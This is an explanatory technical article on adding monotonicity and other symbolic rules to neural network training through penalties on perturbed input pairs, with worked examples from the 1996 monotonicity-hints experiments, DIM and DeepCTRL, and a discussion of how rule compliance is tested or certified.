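# Training neural networks to obey symbolic rules with penalties on perturbed inputs, and when the rules hold

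## How a rule becomes a penalty on pairs of inputs

Developers use rule penalties to teach a neural network something they already know. For example, a doctor knows that higher blood pressure, with everything else the same, does not lower a patient's risk of heart disease. A network that learns only from patient records may still predict a lower risk at a higher pressure, because the records are noisy and few of them are relevant. To discourage this, developers run the network on a patient's record and on a copy with the pressure raised, and add a penalty to the training loss whenever the predicted risk is lower for the copy. Sill and Abu-Mostafa first applied the idea in 1996, in *Monotonicity Hints*, using credit and medical data.

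A *rule* is a statement, known or assumed before training, that relates a model's inputs to its outputs. The blood-pressure rule is *monotonic*, meaning that the output never decreases when one chosen input rises and the others stay fixed. A monotonic rule can also require that the output never increase, as when a higher price should never raise predicted sales. Other rules concern symmetry. If text A contradicts text B, then B contradicts A, so a network that checks two texts for contradiction should give the same verdict in either order.

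### The task loss and the penalty weight

The network takes an input x, a list of numbers such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure, and produces an output f(x). In ordinary training each input comes with a label, and the *task loss* measures the error of the outputs against the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the usual task loss is cross-entropy. If p is the predicted risk of a disease, the loss is −ln(p) for a patient who has the disease and −ln(1 − p) for one who does not. A prediction of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.20 if the patient is ill and 0.36 if the patient is healthy. Training computes how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters, shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

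Adding a rule takes a second quantity, the rule loss, which is zero when the outputs obey the rule and positive when they break it. Training then reduces the sum

total loss = task loss + λ × rule loss

in which λ, the *penalty weight*, is a number that the developer fixes before training. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, describe this sum as the conventional way of bringing rules into deep learning. They also name a condition on it: the rule loss must vary smoothly enough with the network's parameters for training to find a direction that lowers it. A bare count of violations fails that condition, since a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count where it was.

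When λ is zero, the rule has no effect on training. Raising λ makes the network follow the rule more strictly but leaves less room to fit the labels. The value of λ means little by itself because the task loss and the rule loss may have different units. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, conclude that there is no straightforward way to choose its starting value.

### Why the rule needs two inputs

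Suppose the network predicts a risk of 0.30 for a patient with a systolic pressure of 120. That prediction cannot break the rule by itself, whatever its value, because the rule concerns how predictions change with pressure. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out more generally, in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, that when a specification covers the whole input space and has no fixed reference point, a counterexample requires two inputs. Monotonicity is a hyperproperty, the computer science term for a requirement that relates several runs of the same system.

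Fitting the labels does not guarantee that a model obeys a rule such as "higher blood pressure never lowers the predicted risk." A dataset seldom contains two patients who differ only in blood pressure, and if it did, the one with lower pressure might by chance be the one who fell ill. Even when the data follow a rule perfectly, a model that fits them can break it. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five loan applicants, among whom the loan never shrinks as the work contract gets longer. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a chain of threshold questions, can fit all five correctly. But between the training points, where no label contradicts it, the tree offers a "high" loan to someone with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9, and only a "medium" loan to the same person at a length of 10.

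The training program checks the rule on a *perturbed pair* of inputs. It copies an input x, raises only the feature that the rule is about by a step δ, and feeds both x and the copy x′ to the same network. The copy needs no label, because the check compares the network's two outputs with each other rather than with a correct answer. Developers can therefore make as many pairs as they like from unlabelled or invented records.

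Changing only one input matters because any change in the prediction is then due to that input. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) instead compares separate observations in a batch. It fits a straight line to the network's predictions, sorts the batch by prediction, and penalises each step on which the predictions climb less than the line does. Neighbours in this ordering differ in many inputs at once, so a shortfall may be unrelated to the rule. Because the line is fitted to the network's own predictions, predictions that decreased along a straight line would match it exactly and incur no penalty. Only the task loss would then correct the direction.

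### The pair penalty

For an increasing rule, the two outputs of a perturbed pair should satisfy f(x′) ≥ f(x). Moving everything to one side gives f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 0, so the difference f(x) − f(x′) is already a measure of violation: when the output drops, it equals the size of the drop. It will not do as a loss, though. When the output rises the difference is negative, and training could lower the total loss without end by making the network ever steeper. Cutting the difference off at zero removes that incentive and gives the *pair penalty*:

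max(0, f(x) − f(x′))

Machine-learning papers often write the penalty for an increasing rule as ReLU(f(x) − f(x′)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a decreasing rule, the two outputs are swapped. Rules with conditions can be handled in a similar way. For the rule that a class becomes more probable once some feature passes a threshold a, Seo and colleagues multiply the penalty by two factors, each either 0 or 1, so that it applies only to pairs with the original below the threshold and the copy above it.

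Many versions square the drop, as Sill and Abu-Mostafa did. The effect is easiest to follow with numbers. Let the predicted risk be 0.30 at a pressure of 120 and 0.27 at 126. The output has dropped by 0.03, so the pair penalty is 0.03 and its square is 0.0009. If the patient is in fact ill, the task loss on the original record is 1.20, and the penalty weight decides how much the violation adds to it:

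| λ | Added by the plain penalty | Added by the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.09 |

Training responds more to how these amounts change than to their size. Raising the prediction at 120 by 0.001, towards the label, lowers the task loss by about 0.0033, but it also widens the drop and adds λ × 0.001 to the penalty term. At λ = 1 the total still falls, so the drop has to close through a higher prediction at 126, which doesn't affect the task loss because the copy has no label. At λ = 10 the total would rise, so training also lowers the prediction at 120, away from the correct answer, until the two outputs meet. With the squared penalty, this happens only when λ passes about 56, because the slope of a square is small near zero. In a real network the same parameters produce both outputs, so the two can't move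 as independently as this example assumes.

As a violation shrinks, a squared penalty exerts less pressure to remove the rest of it, so large violations are removed first and small ones tend to remain. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, where they used a squared penalty on the slope of the output. Their original formula always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant to the formula.

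### From pairs to slopes

The drop in the example took place over a step of 6 units of pressure, which makes 0.03 / 6 = 0.005 per unit. Dividing by the step in this way turns the pair penalty into a penalty on the average slope between the two inputs. If the step then shrinks towards zero, the average slope becomes the slope at a point, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the penalty becomes

max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)

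This penalty is positive exactly where the output is falling. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty of this type at every training example. Liu and colleagues square the penalty and average it over points drawn at random from the whole input region.

For a smooth function, the slope is never negative exactly when no pair shows a drop, so the two forms express the same rule. They can disagree when only a limited number of inputs are checked. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 at a pressure of 120, 0.28 at 123 and 0.31 at 126. The pair 120 and 126 spans the dip and incurs no penalty. A slope penalty would be positive at 121, where the risk is falling, but zero at 125, where it is rising again. Without dividing by the step size, halving a small step roughly halves the plain penalty and quarters the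 squared one, so a penalty weight λ that suits one step size does not carry over to another. The slope form also takes more computation, because training must differentiate a derivative, while the pair form needs only a second run of the network.

When a rule covers several inputs, it matters where the cut-off is applied. Gupta and colleagues apply it to the sum of the slopes. If the slope is +0.02 in one input and −0.01 in another, the sum is positive and the violation goes unpenalised. Liu and colleagues apply the cut-off to each slope separately, which catches the violation. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, goes further by giving each input its own term and weight. Seow prices catastrophe bonds, which repay investors only if disaster losses stay below a threshold. The price should never rise with the frequency of disasters or with the interest rate, and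 it should never fall as the threshold rises.

### Constant outputs

A network that predicts a risk of 0.25 for every patient obeys the blood-pressure rule perfectly. The outputs for every perturbed pair differ by 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and every slope is zero, so there is no penalty. Any constant prediction also satisfies every *non-strict* monotonic rule, which forbids the output from falling but allows it to stay level. Minimizing the rule loss alone could therefore produce a model that has learned nothing. The task loss prevents this. If half the patients are ill, the best constant prediction is 0.5, which gives a task loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per patient, and a model with any skill at telling ill patients from healthy ones can achieve a lower loss.

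That protection weakens as λ grows. Gupta and colleagues alternated between training on the task loss and training on the rule loss, using an artificial function of two inputs. When the rule loss dominated, flat lines replaced the target function's curved contours, a sign that the output had stopped responding to at least one input.

A model can also score well on a non-strict rule when its predictions barely respond to the input. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, predicted how people in Chicago travel, under the rule that a mode of transport should not become more popular as it becomes more expensive. One of their models learned a cost coefficient for each traveller and replaced any coefficient of the wrong sign with zero. It scored 1.000 on this non-strict rule, but on the strict rule, which requires demand to fall, it averaged 0.426 over ten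 training runs. So for many travellers, predicted demand changed little or not at all with cost. A variant that kept every coefficient nonzero and of the correct sign scored 0.999 on the strict rule and also fitted the data somewhat better.

A developer who wants a strict rule can add a margin m to the penalty, making it max(0, m + f(x) − f(x′)), which is positive when the outputs are equal. Some rules, however, allow only a constant output. Boetius and Leue discuss the requirement that any two inputs lying close together receive the same class. A chain of small steps connects any input to any other, so a network that meets this requirement everywhere must put all inputs in one class, whatever the value of λ.

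### Soft and hard constraints

A penalty makes the rule a *soft constraint*. Training pushes the network towards obeying the rule, but the network may still violate it where doing so reduces the task loss enough. A *hard constraint* is guaranteed to hold, whether by the network's design, by a proof about the finished network, or by a correction of its output. Seow proves a simple guarantee by design for networks built from adjustable one-variable curves. If every curve on every path from an input to the output is non-decreasing, the output is non-decreasing in that input. Such guarantees can make a network less flexible. Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with only non-negative weights is always convex, so its output can bend upwards but never level off.

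The right kind of constraint depends on how much one trusts the rule. Feng and colleagues prefer soft constraints for travel demand because some people behave irregularly, and a penalty allows for that. Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalty weights for non-negotiable requirements, because lowering the weight relaxes the requirement and can pass for routine tuning. One alternative is a *multiplier*, a penalty weight that the training procedure itself raises while the network violates the rule.

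Seow proves that, under some technical conditions, the lowest achievable total loss approaches the lowest task loss achievable under the hard constraint as the penalty weights go to infinity. The theorem applies to exact minima and a penalty averaged over the entire input domain. Actual training uses finite weights, stops short of the exact minimum, and estimates the average from a finite number of points, so a network can finish with a measured penalty of zero and still break the rule on other inputs.

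### Three senses in which a rule can hold

Saying that a trained network obeys a rule can mean that the rule holds on a sample of test inputs, that a search found no violations, or that a proof covers every input in a stated region.

Results on a sample of inputs are the easiest evidence to obtain. Seo and colleagues report a *verification ratio*, the share of tested inputs on which the output satisfies the rule. Despite its name, the ratio verifies nothing beyond those inputs. Suppose a network breaks the rule in one small dip, which a random check has a 0.5% chance of hitting. The chance that 200 independent checks all miss the dip is 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so this faulty network would get a perfect score more than a third of the time. It would take about 600 checks to push that chance below 5%. At 95% confidence, 200 checks without a violation support only the claim that violations occur in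 fewer than about 1.5% of cases, and only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

A search looks for a *counterexample*, a specific input or pair of inputs on which the network breaks the rule, by trying likely places instead of drawing inputs at random. To test whether a model is monotonic, Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate it, use a logic solver to compute pairs on which the tree breaks the rule, and try those pairs on the model itself. In their tests on 90 models, this could find violations more effectively than random testing. A pair that also breaks the rule on the model proves that the model isn't monotonic. If the solver finds no violation in the tree, the tree is monotonic, but the model may not be.

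Liu and colleagues show that plotting a network's output against one feature at a time can miss a violation. They trained a network with a monotonicity penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, in which 4 of the 13 features should act monotonically. For one person in the data, they plotted the output against each of the four features in turn, and every plot looked right. Yet a second record received a higher score than that person's, even though none of its four monotonic features was higher and all its other features were equal. Each plot varied one of the four features and held the other three at that person's values, so none passed through the region where the network violated monotonicity.

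*Certification* is a mathematical proof that a trained network obeys the rule everywhere in a stated input region. Liu and colleagues obtain one by computing the network's lowest slope in the region, or a safe lower bound on it. If that number is not negative, the output never decreases as the input rises within the region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that checking the monotonicity of an arbitrary trained network is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many tools therefore use bounds that are deliberately too wide. If even these bounds respect the rule, the proof is sound. If they do not, the reported counterexample may be a false alarm, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), and someone has to run the network on that pair of inputs to confirm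 a violation.

A proof that a network obeys a rule applies only to the stated region of inputs. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a network that detects wildfires, used a solver to check monotonicity in 2,011 queries, each covering one sample and a fixed range of changes to it. The solver proved the rule for 56.39% of the samples and found counterexamples for the other 43.61%. Each proof covers the full range of changes to its sample, but doesn't show that the rule holds for new images.

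## Monotonicity hints on credit and medical data, 1996

Sill and Abu-Mostafa used the word "hint" for anything known about the function to be learned beyond the labelled examples. They tested the monotonicity hint on two small datasets, one of credit card applicants and one of men whose blood tests might reveal heavy drinking. They wanted a model more flexible than a linear one, which is too rigid for many problems, but more constrained than an unrestricted neural network, which can fit noise.

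### Drawing the perturbed pairs

To make a perturbed pair, they drew an input x from a multidimensional Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data, then made a copy x′ with one feature shifted. They picked this feature at random from the monotonic ones and drew a positive shift, for example a number between 0 and 1. They added the shift if the output should rise with the feature and subtracted it if the output should fall. In both cases the output should not drop from x to x′, so the same squared penalty applies.

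In the experiments they generated 500 pairs for each feature, which made 3,000 pairs for the credit data and 2,500 for the liver data.

### The penalty weight as a strength of belief

Call the average squared drop over all such pairs V. Before looking at any labels, Sill and Abu-Mostafa gave each possible network a probability proportional to e^(−λV), so that networks become exponentially less probable the more they violate monotonicity. In Bayesian statistics this starting probability is a prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies it by the probability that the network assigns to the observed labels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

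log-probability of the network = log-probability of the labels − λV + a constant

For yes-or-no labels, the first term on the right is the negative cross-entropy summed over the training cases, so the most probable network minimises the task loss plus λV. The penalty weight λ represents how strongly the developer believes in the rule.

The experiments used λ = 5000. At that value, the prior makes a network with V = 0.005 e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times less probable than a perfectly monotonic one. With 550 training cases, the network can offset this by lowering the cross-entropy by an average of 25/550 ≈ 0.045 per case. With ten times as many cases, 0.0045 per case would be enough, so the labels can outweigh the prior if there are enough of them. A developer who averages the task loss over the cases instead of summing it has to divide λ by the number of cases to keep the same prior, which gives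 about 9 here.

Sill and Abu-Mostafa believed only that the best approximation the network could represent was probably close to monotonic. They chose the figure of 5000 somewhat arbitrarily as a high value, without tuning it or basing it on any estimate of that belief. *Monotonicity and connectedness in learning systems* (Sill, 1998) recommends the penalty for cases where strict monotonicity may not hold.

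### The two experiments

The credit data held 690 cases with 15 features each. Sill and Abu-Mostafa used the six continuous features and dropped 24 cases with missing values, leaving 666. They say the label records whether the applicant defaulted. *Credit Approval* (Quinlan, 1987), the dataset's description, identifies the two classes only as plus and minus, so the label may instead record whether the application was approved.

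The liver data contained five blood test results for each of 345 men, and the task was to predict how many drinks each man had per day. Sill and Abu-Mostafa scaled the number of drinks to a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1.0.

They compared a linear model with three versions of a small neural network, which had six hidden units for the credit data and three for the liver data. They trained the first on the labels until the fit stopped improving. They trained the second with early stopping, which uses the weights from the point in training when the error on held-out validation cases was lowest. They trained the third with the monotonicity penalty. They split each dataset at random 200 times, into 550 training and 116 test cases for credit and 270 and 75 for liver, and averaged the results.

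| Method | Credit, training error | Credit, test error | Liver, training error | Liver, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 22.7% | 23.7% | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Network | 15.2% | 24.6% | 0.640 | 0.920 |
| Network, early stopping | 18.8% | 23.4% | 0.758 | 0.871 |
| Network with hints | 18.7% | 21.8% | 0.758 | 0.830 |

Without hints or early stopping, the network clearly overfitted, with the best fit to the training cases and the worst results on the test cases. With hints, it fitted the training cases less closely and predicted the test cases better. On a test set of 116 applicants, the network with hints made about three fewer mistakes than the plain network and about two fewer than the one with early stopping.

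Networks trained with hints had almost the same training error as those trained with early stopping, but lower test error on both datasets. Restricting the network to roughly monotonic functions therefore seems to have helped more than stopping training early. The comparison is not quite even, because early stopping set aside 100 of the 550 credit training cases and 70 of the 270 liver ones for validation, so some of the hints' advantage may come from the extra training data.

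The margins reported for the test errors, ±0.2 or ±0.3 percentage points on the credit data, measure variation between random splits. Each applicant appeared in about 35 of the 200 test sets, so the results are far from independent, and the margins understate the uncertainty about the error rate on a new group of applicants.

### How far the violations fell

Sill and Abu-Mostafa also measured violations on 100 new pairs per feature. The hints reduced the mean squared violation from 0.005115 to 0.000020 on the credit data and from 0.004967 to 0.000002 on the liver data. In the networks without hints, violations changed along with overfitting during training, which suggests that these networks broke the rule largely by fitting noise.

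An average this low can still include serious violations. A value of 0.000020 could mean that the predicted probability drops by 0.0045 on every pair, or that it drops by 0.14 on one pair in a thousand and never elsewhere. The fresh pairs also came from the same Gaussian as the training pairs, so they tested the rule only where that Gaussian makes inputs likely. If one feature was income, for example, the Gaussian would seldom produce very rich people. In the terms of the previous section, this is evidence from a sample, because Sill and Abu-Mostafa did not search for counterexamples or attempt a proof.

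### Reading the directions off a linear model

The rule was partly a guess. The bank's data were confidential, so every feature name in the credit data is a meaningless symbol. Sill and Abu-Mostafa assumed that the six features were quantities such as salary and debt, and that the output should be monotonic in all of them. To find the directions, they trained a linear model on the training data and took a positive weight to mean that the output should rise with the feature, and a negative weight to mean that it should fall. They did the same for the liver data, although the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Liver Disorders* (1990) names all five blood tests, so a doctor could have suggested directions.

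The only prior knowledge in these experiments was therefore that each feature acts in one direction, and the direction itself came from the labels. Magdon-Ismail and Sill later proved, in *A Linear Fit Gets the Correct Monotonicity Directions* (2008), that this method finds the correct directions, given enough data, if the target is monotonic in every feature and the features are either independent or jointly Gaussian. It can fail when the features depend on each other in other ways.

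A linear fit can give an input's weight the wrong sign. Suppose a score jumps by 10 when x₁ reaches 2 and falls by 1 for every unit of x₂. The data contain only the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with scores of −1, 0 and 9. The linear formula −5 + 5x₁ + 4x₂ fits all three points exactly, but its weight on x₂ is positive even though the score falls as x₂ rises. A penalty based on that weight would push the network in the wrong direction. The lower test errors in 1996 suggest that the directions that mattered most were right, but they do not confirm each one.

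### Why a roughly true rule can raise accuracy

Sill and Abu-Mostafa point out that their gains do not prove that the true relationships are monotonic. A slightly false rule adds some error because the network can no longer represent the target exactly, but it also removes some error by keeping the network from fitting some of the noise. With few training cases, the reduction in error can be larger than the increase.

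Suppose 20% of low earners and 21% of high earners default, so the rule "a higher salary never raises the risk" is slightly false. A bank estimates the two rates from 20 customers in each group. If it uses each group's own share of defaults, its typical error (root mean squared error) is about 9.0 percentage points. If it instead applies the rule, it treats any higher default rate among high earners as noise and gives both groups their joint average. This reduces the typical error to about 7.8 points. With 20,000 customers in each group, applying the same rule raises the typical error from 0.29 to 0.54 points, because the bank now has enough data to detect the real difference but still averages the two groups.

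For strictly monotonic models, *DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of how well chemicals dissolve, gives a short proof of the noise-limiting effect. The monotonic models are a subset of all the models in a class, so the best of them cannot fit random labels better than the best of the whole class. How much worse they fit depends on the data, partly because monotonicity directly relates two applicants only when one ranks at least as high as the other on every feature, counting each feature in its expected direction. If six features were independent, this would be true of only about 3% of pairs. Sill's thesis shows that monotonic functions can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points if no point ranks above another, but that their flexibility is modest for many input distributions.

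There is also a limit to how much a false rule can reduce accuracy, because a network that ignores salary incurs no penalty, whichever direction the rule takes. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, concludes that, for any λ, the best achievable penalised model loses no more accuracy than it would if the constrained features were dropped. In Kriuk's wildfire data, dropping four weather features lowered a 0-to-1 classification score by 0.0427, while forcing the model to be monotonic in them lowered it by 0.0179. In the 1996 experiments the rule covered every input, so the limit is only the error of a constant prediction, which is 1.0 on the liver data.

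Results on other small datasets are mixed. In *Monotonic Networks*, Sill tested a network that is monotonic by design on 196 corporate bonds. Its test error was 3.43, against 3.77 for the best ordinary network with early stopping. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012) applies a similar penalty to Bayesian networks, which are built from tables of conditional probabilities. Koklev (2025) reports in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that this work improved accuracy when data were sparse.

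Koklev's own results are less favourable. They come from boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, trained with and without hard monotonic constraints. Koklev measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On a German dataset with 700 training cases, the constraints changed AUC by anything from a 1.1% loss to a 0.5% gain, depending on the software, and no difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. On Polish company bankruptcies, with constraints on 41 of 64 features, AUC fell by 2.0% to 2.9%. Koklev tuned every model, constrained or not, over hundreds of settings, which probably left less overfitting for the constraints to remove than in the plain networks of 1996.

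### DIM: measuring violations against a linear trend

Salim and colleagues also argue that monotonicity reduces overfitting, but their 2025 method, DIM, compares different observations with a fitted line instead of using perturbed pairs. A perturbed pair already provides an objective reference for what counts as a violation, since the output must not drop when one input increases and the others stay fixed, though they argue that earlier penalties lacked such a reference.

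Because DIM does not hold the other inputs fixed, it can penalise a model that obeys the rule perfectly. For example, a model that outputs x₁ + x₂ predicts 0, 3 and 4 for observations at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 1). A line fitted to these predictions against x₁ has a slope of about 1.21, so it rises by about 2.43 between the second and third observations, where x₁ rises by 2. The prediction rises by only 1, because x₂ falls. DIM counts the shortfall of 1.43 as a violation, although raising x₁ alone always raises the output. The penalty pulls predictions towards a linear trend in the chosen feature, which may reduce overfitting whether or not it makes the model monotonic.

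Salim and colleagues tested DIM on 67,498 pairs of places in Chicago, predicting the number of ride-hailing trips between them. They trained four types of network and applied the penalty to one of five features at a time, setting λ to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and feature, the best of the five penalised runs had a lower mean squared error on the test data than the run without a penalty. The largest reduction was 36%.

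Picking the best of five runs exaggerates the method's benefit. If the penalty had no effect and the runs differed only by chance, the best of five would still beat a sixth run five times out of six, or in about 17 of 20 combinations. Of all 100 penalised runs, 56 beat the unpenalised baseline. The two types of network with the highest error without the penalty improved in 42 of 50 runs, and the other two in 14 of 50. Each type had only one unpenalised run as the baseline for all five features, so a baseline that was poor by chance could account for many apparent gains. For the convolutional network, the settings with the lowest squared error also raised the mean absolute error on all five features.

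The results were more consistent on 5,000 artificial cases, where 47 of 60 penalised runs beat the baseline and the largest reduction was 19.6%. Salim and colleagues added random bumps to the target, so the rule was only roughly true in these cases. They do not report how often the trained networks violate monotonicity on test inputs for either dataset, so the experiments are evidence only about accuracy.

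## DeepCTRL: a method whose rule strength can be changed after training

With a fixed penalty weight λ, a developer has to train a new network for each value they want to try. DeepCTRL, which Seo and colleagues developed at Google Cloud AI, trains one network for a range of weights. The user then sets the *rule strength* α, normally between 0 and 1, and can change it from one prediction to the next without retraining. Seo and colleagues tested the method on data about a double pendulum, weekly shop sales and heart disease, and it improved accuracy on some of the data but not all.

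### Two encoders and a decision block

DeepCTRL feeds the input x to two small networks, a data encoder and a rule encoder. Each turns x into a list of numbers. DeepCTRL multiplies the data encoder's list by 1 − α and the rule encoder's list by α, then joins them end to end. A third network, the decision block, computes the prediction from the joined list. At α = 0 the rule encoder's list is all zeros, so the prediction depends only on the data encoder, and at α = 1 it depends only on the rule encoder.

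In the heart disease model, each encoder has a layer of 100 units and produces 16 numbers. The decision block is just a weighted sum, followed by a sigmoid function that turns the sum into a probability. The score before the sigmoid is therefore

score = α r(x) + (1 − α) d(x) + b

where r(x) and d(x) are the weighted sums of the two encoders' outputs and b is a constant. Suppose that for some patient r rises by 0.02 for each extra point of systolic pressure, while d falls by 0.01. The score then changes by 0.02α − 0.01(1 − α) per point, which is positive once α exceeds 1/3. Above that strength the model obeys the blood-pressure rule for this patient, and below it the model breaks the rule. The pendulum and sales models have an extra layer in the decision block, so α need not have such a simple effect there.

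### One α for the outputs and the loss

During training, the program draws a new α for each mini-batch, a group of 32 records that it processes together. It uses this α both to scale the encoders' outputs and to weight the loss:

loss = α × rule loss + ρ × (1 − α) × task loss

The scale factor ρ is a constant that the program computes before training. Dividing the loss by ρ(1 − α) gives the usual sum of the task loss and λ times the rule loss, with λ = α / (ρ(1 − α)). If ρ is 1, rule strengths α of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to penalty weights λ of 1, 9 and 99. At α = 1, the labels have no influence.

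Each encoder specialises because the same α weights both the encoders' outputs and the losses. When α is close to 0, nearly all of the prediction comes from the data encoder and nearly all of the loss is the task loss. When α is close to 1, the rule encoder and the rule loss take over these roles.

Seo and colleagues strengthen this separation by drawing α from Beta(0.1, 0.1), a U-shaped distribution that strongly favours values near 0 and 1. About 81% of draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and 64% within 0.01, compared with 20% and 2% for a uniform distribution. The loss multiplies the task loss by 1 − α and the network multiplies the rule encoder's output by α, so the labels affect the rule encoder in proportion to α(1 − α). That product averages 0.042 under Beta(0.1, 0.1) and 0.167 under a uniform distribution. Other things being equal, the rule encoder therefore learns about a quarter as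 much from the labels as it would with uniform draws.

Only 19% of the rule strengths drawn during training fall between 0.1 and 0.9, although Seo and colleagues say an intermediate strength typically works best. At those strengths, the network has to interpolate between the extremes it mostly trained on.

On the pendulum task, they compared Beta(β, β) for five values of β between 0.05 and 1, where β = 1 gives the uniform distribution. The rule loss on this task is much larger than the task loss. Uniform draws gave worse results, and the rule dominated the network's behaviour at any strength above 0.1. They settled on β = 0.1 for most cases, though slightly higher or lower values made little difference.

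### Alternatives to scaling the encoders

The idea of varying the loss weights during training is older than DeepCTRL. In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga (2020) trained a single model on a distribution of loss weights to replace a collection of models, each trained with different weights. As *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) explains, the program draws the weights for each mini-batch, uses them in the loss, and also gives them to the network as an extra input.

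Seo and colleagues tested a similar design on the pendulum, a single network that receives α alongside x. It had the same information as DeepCTRL but did no better on prediction error or verification ratio. They also tested versions that kept the two encoders but joined or added their outputs without scaling them by α. These versions reached very high verification ratios, because the rule loss dominated, but made larger errors than DeepCTRL at intermediate strengths. Users also can't adjust the rule strength of these versions after training, because α appears only in the loss and so doesn't affect predictions.

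Seo and colleagues offered further evidence that the encoders learn different things by plotting their outputs for 9,000 test inputs with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers near each other on a plane. The two encoders' outputs formed separate groups. This is weak evidence, because the outputs of two networks with different random starting weights would probably form separate groups even before training.

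### What the scale factor corrects

The scale factor ρ multiplies the task loss to correct for the two losses having different units. It equals the untrained network's rule loss divided by its task loss. Suppose the rule loss starts at 50 and the task loss at 0.5. Without ρ, at a strength of 0.1, the rule contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the total loss and the task contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the rule dominates at a setting meant to favour the labels. With ρ = 50 / 0.5 = 100, the task contributes 45, nine times as much as the rule, which matches the weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

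With this correction, the pendulum network behaved much like an ordinary network at α near 0 and like one trained only on the rule at α near 1. Because losses change during training, Seo and colleagues also tried recomputing ρ after every pass through the data, with similar results. They preferred the fixed value because it gives training a stable target and separated the two encoders better. As evidence of the better separation, they cite a verification ratio of zero at α = 0, meaning that every tested prediction broke the rule. A network that merely ignored the rule would probably obey it sometimes by chance, so a ratio of zero suggests a consistent error in one direction.

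### Perturbed pairs for rules without a gradient

Some rules apply to a single prediction and translate directly into a loss. For example, friction makes a pendulum lose energy, so the rule loss is the amount by which the predicted energy exceeds the current energy, or zero if it does not. Other rules have no such formula, such as the rule Seo and colleagues mention in a blog post about the method, that a blood pressure above 140 is likely to lead to cardiovascular disease. As a true-or-false statement, this rule provides no gradient to show which small changes to the parameters would help.

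For these rules, DeepCTRL pairs inputs with perturbed copies. It runs both through the encoders and the decision block with the same α, then updates all three networks to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses.

The printed version of this algorithm leaves out ρ, and Seo and colleagues do not say why. One possible reason is that the ratio can fail for a pair penalty. If an untrained network's predictions happen to rise with blood pressure for every patient, the initial rule loss is zero, so ρ is also zero and the task loss is lost from training.

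To make a copy, the program increases the feature the rule is about by a fraction of its absolute value drawn uniformly between 0 and 10%. For example, a pressure of 120 rises by 0 to 12 points.

### A threshold at 129.5

If the rule is that heart disease is more likely when systolic pressure exceeds 129.5, DeepCTRL counts the pair penalty only when the original is below that threshold and the copy is above it. This example is only an illustration, because Seo and colleagues used 129.5 to divide patients into groups and trained their heart disease model on the monotonic rule instead.

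A patient at 120 needs an increase of 9.5 points, or 7.9%, to cross the threshold. Since the draws are uniform between 0 and 10%, about 21% of them are large enough. A patient at 117 can reach at most 128.7, so never crosses it.

| Original pressure | Increase needed to cross 129.5 | Share of draws that cross |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 10.7% | 0% |
| 120 | 7.9% | 21% |
| 125 | 3.6% | 64% |
| 129 | 0.4% | 96% |
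| 130 | already above | 0% |

The penalty therefore applies only to patients between about 117.7 and 129.5, and it compares them only with copies below about 142.5. A network could predict a risk of 0.5 for a patient at 110, 0.2 for the same patient anywhere from 117 to 129.5, and 0.3 above that. In every pair the penalty compares, the predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the penalty is zero. Yet the predicted risk is higher at 110 than at 140, the opposite of what the rule requires. More training with the same step size would not reveal the problem.

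The width of this band also depends on how the developer scales the feature. If the developer subtracts an average pressure of 127 and divides by 17, as is common in preprocessing, the threshold becomes 0.147 and a pressure of 129 becomes 0.118. Increasing that value by 10% raises it only to 0.129, so even a patient half a point below the threshold never crosses it. The band shrinks from nearly 12 points of pressure to about 0.2. A pressure of exactly 127 becomes zero, which a 10% increase leaves unchanged, so the copy is identical to the original. The same happens with any feature whose value is naturally zero. For example, under a rule that smoking more cigarettes never lowers the risk, training would never compare a non-smoker with a smoker.

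Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, build on DeepCTRL's penalty but translate threshold rules differently. Their rule is that the probability of disease greatly increases if systolic pressure is above 129.5. They penalise only pairs in which the original input is above the threshold, so the network learns that risk should keep rising beyond that point, but not that risk should be higher above the threshold than below it. A network that predicts a probability of 0.6 for everyone below 129.5, and probabilities that rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 above it, would satisfy a plain version of their penalty but break the rule as worded.

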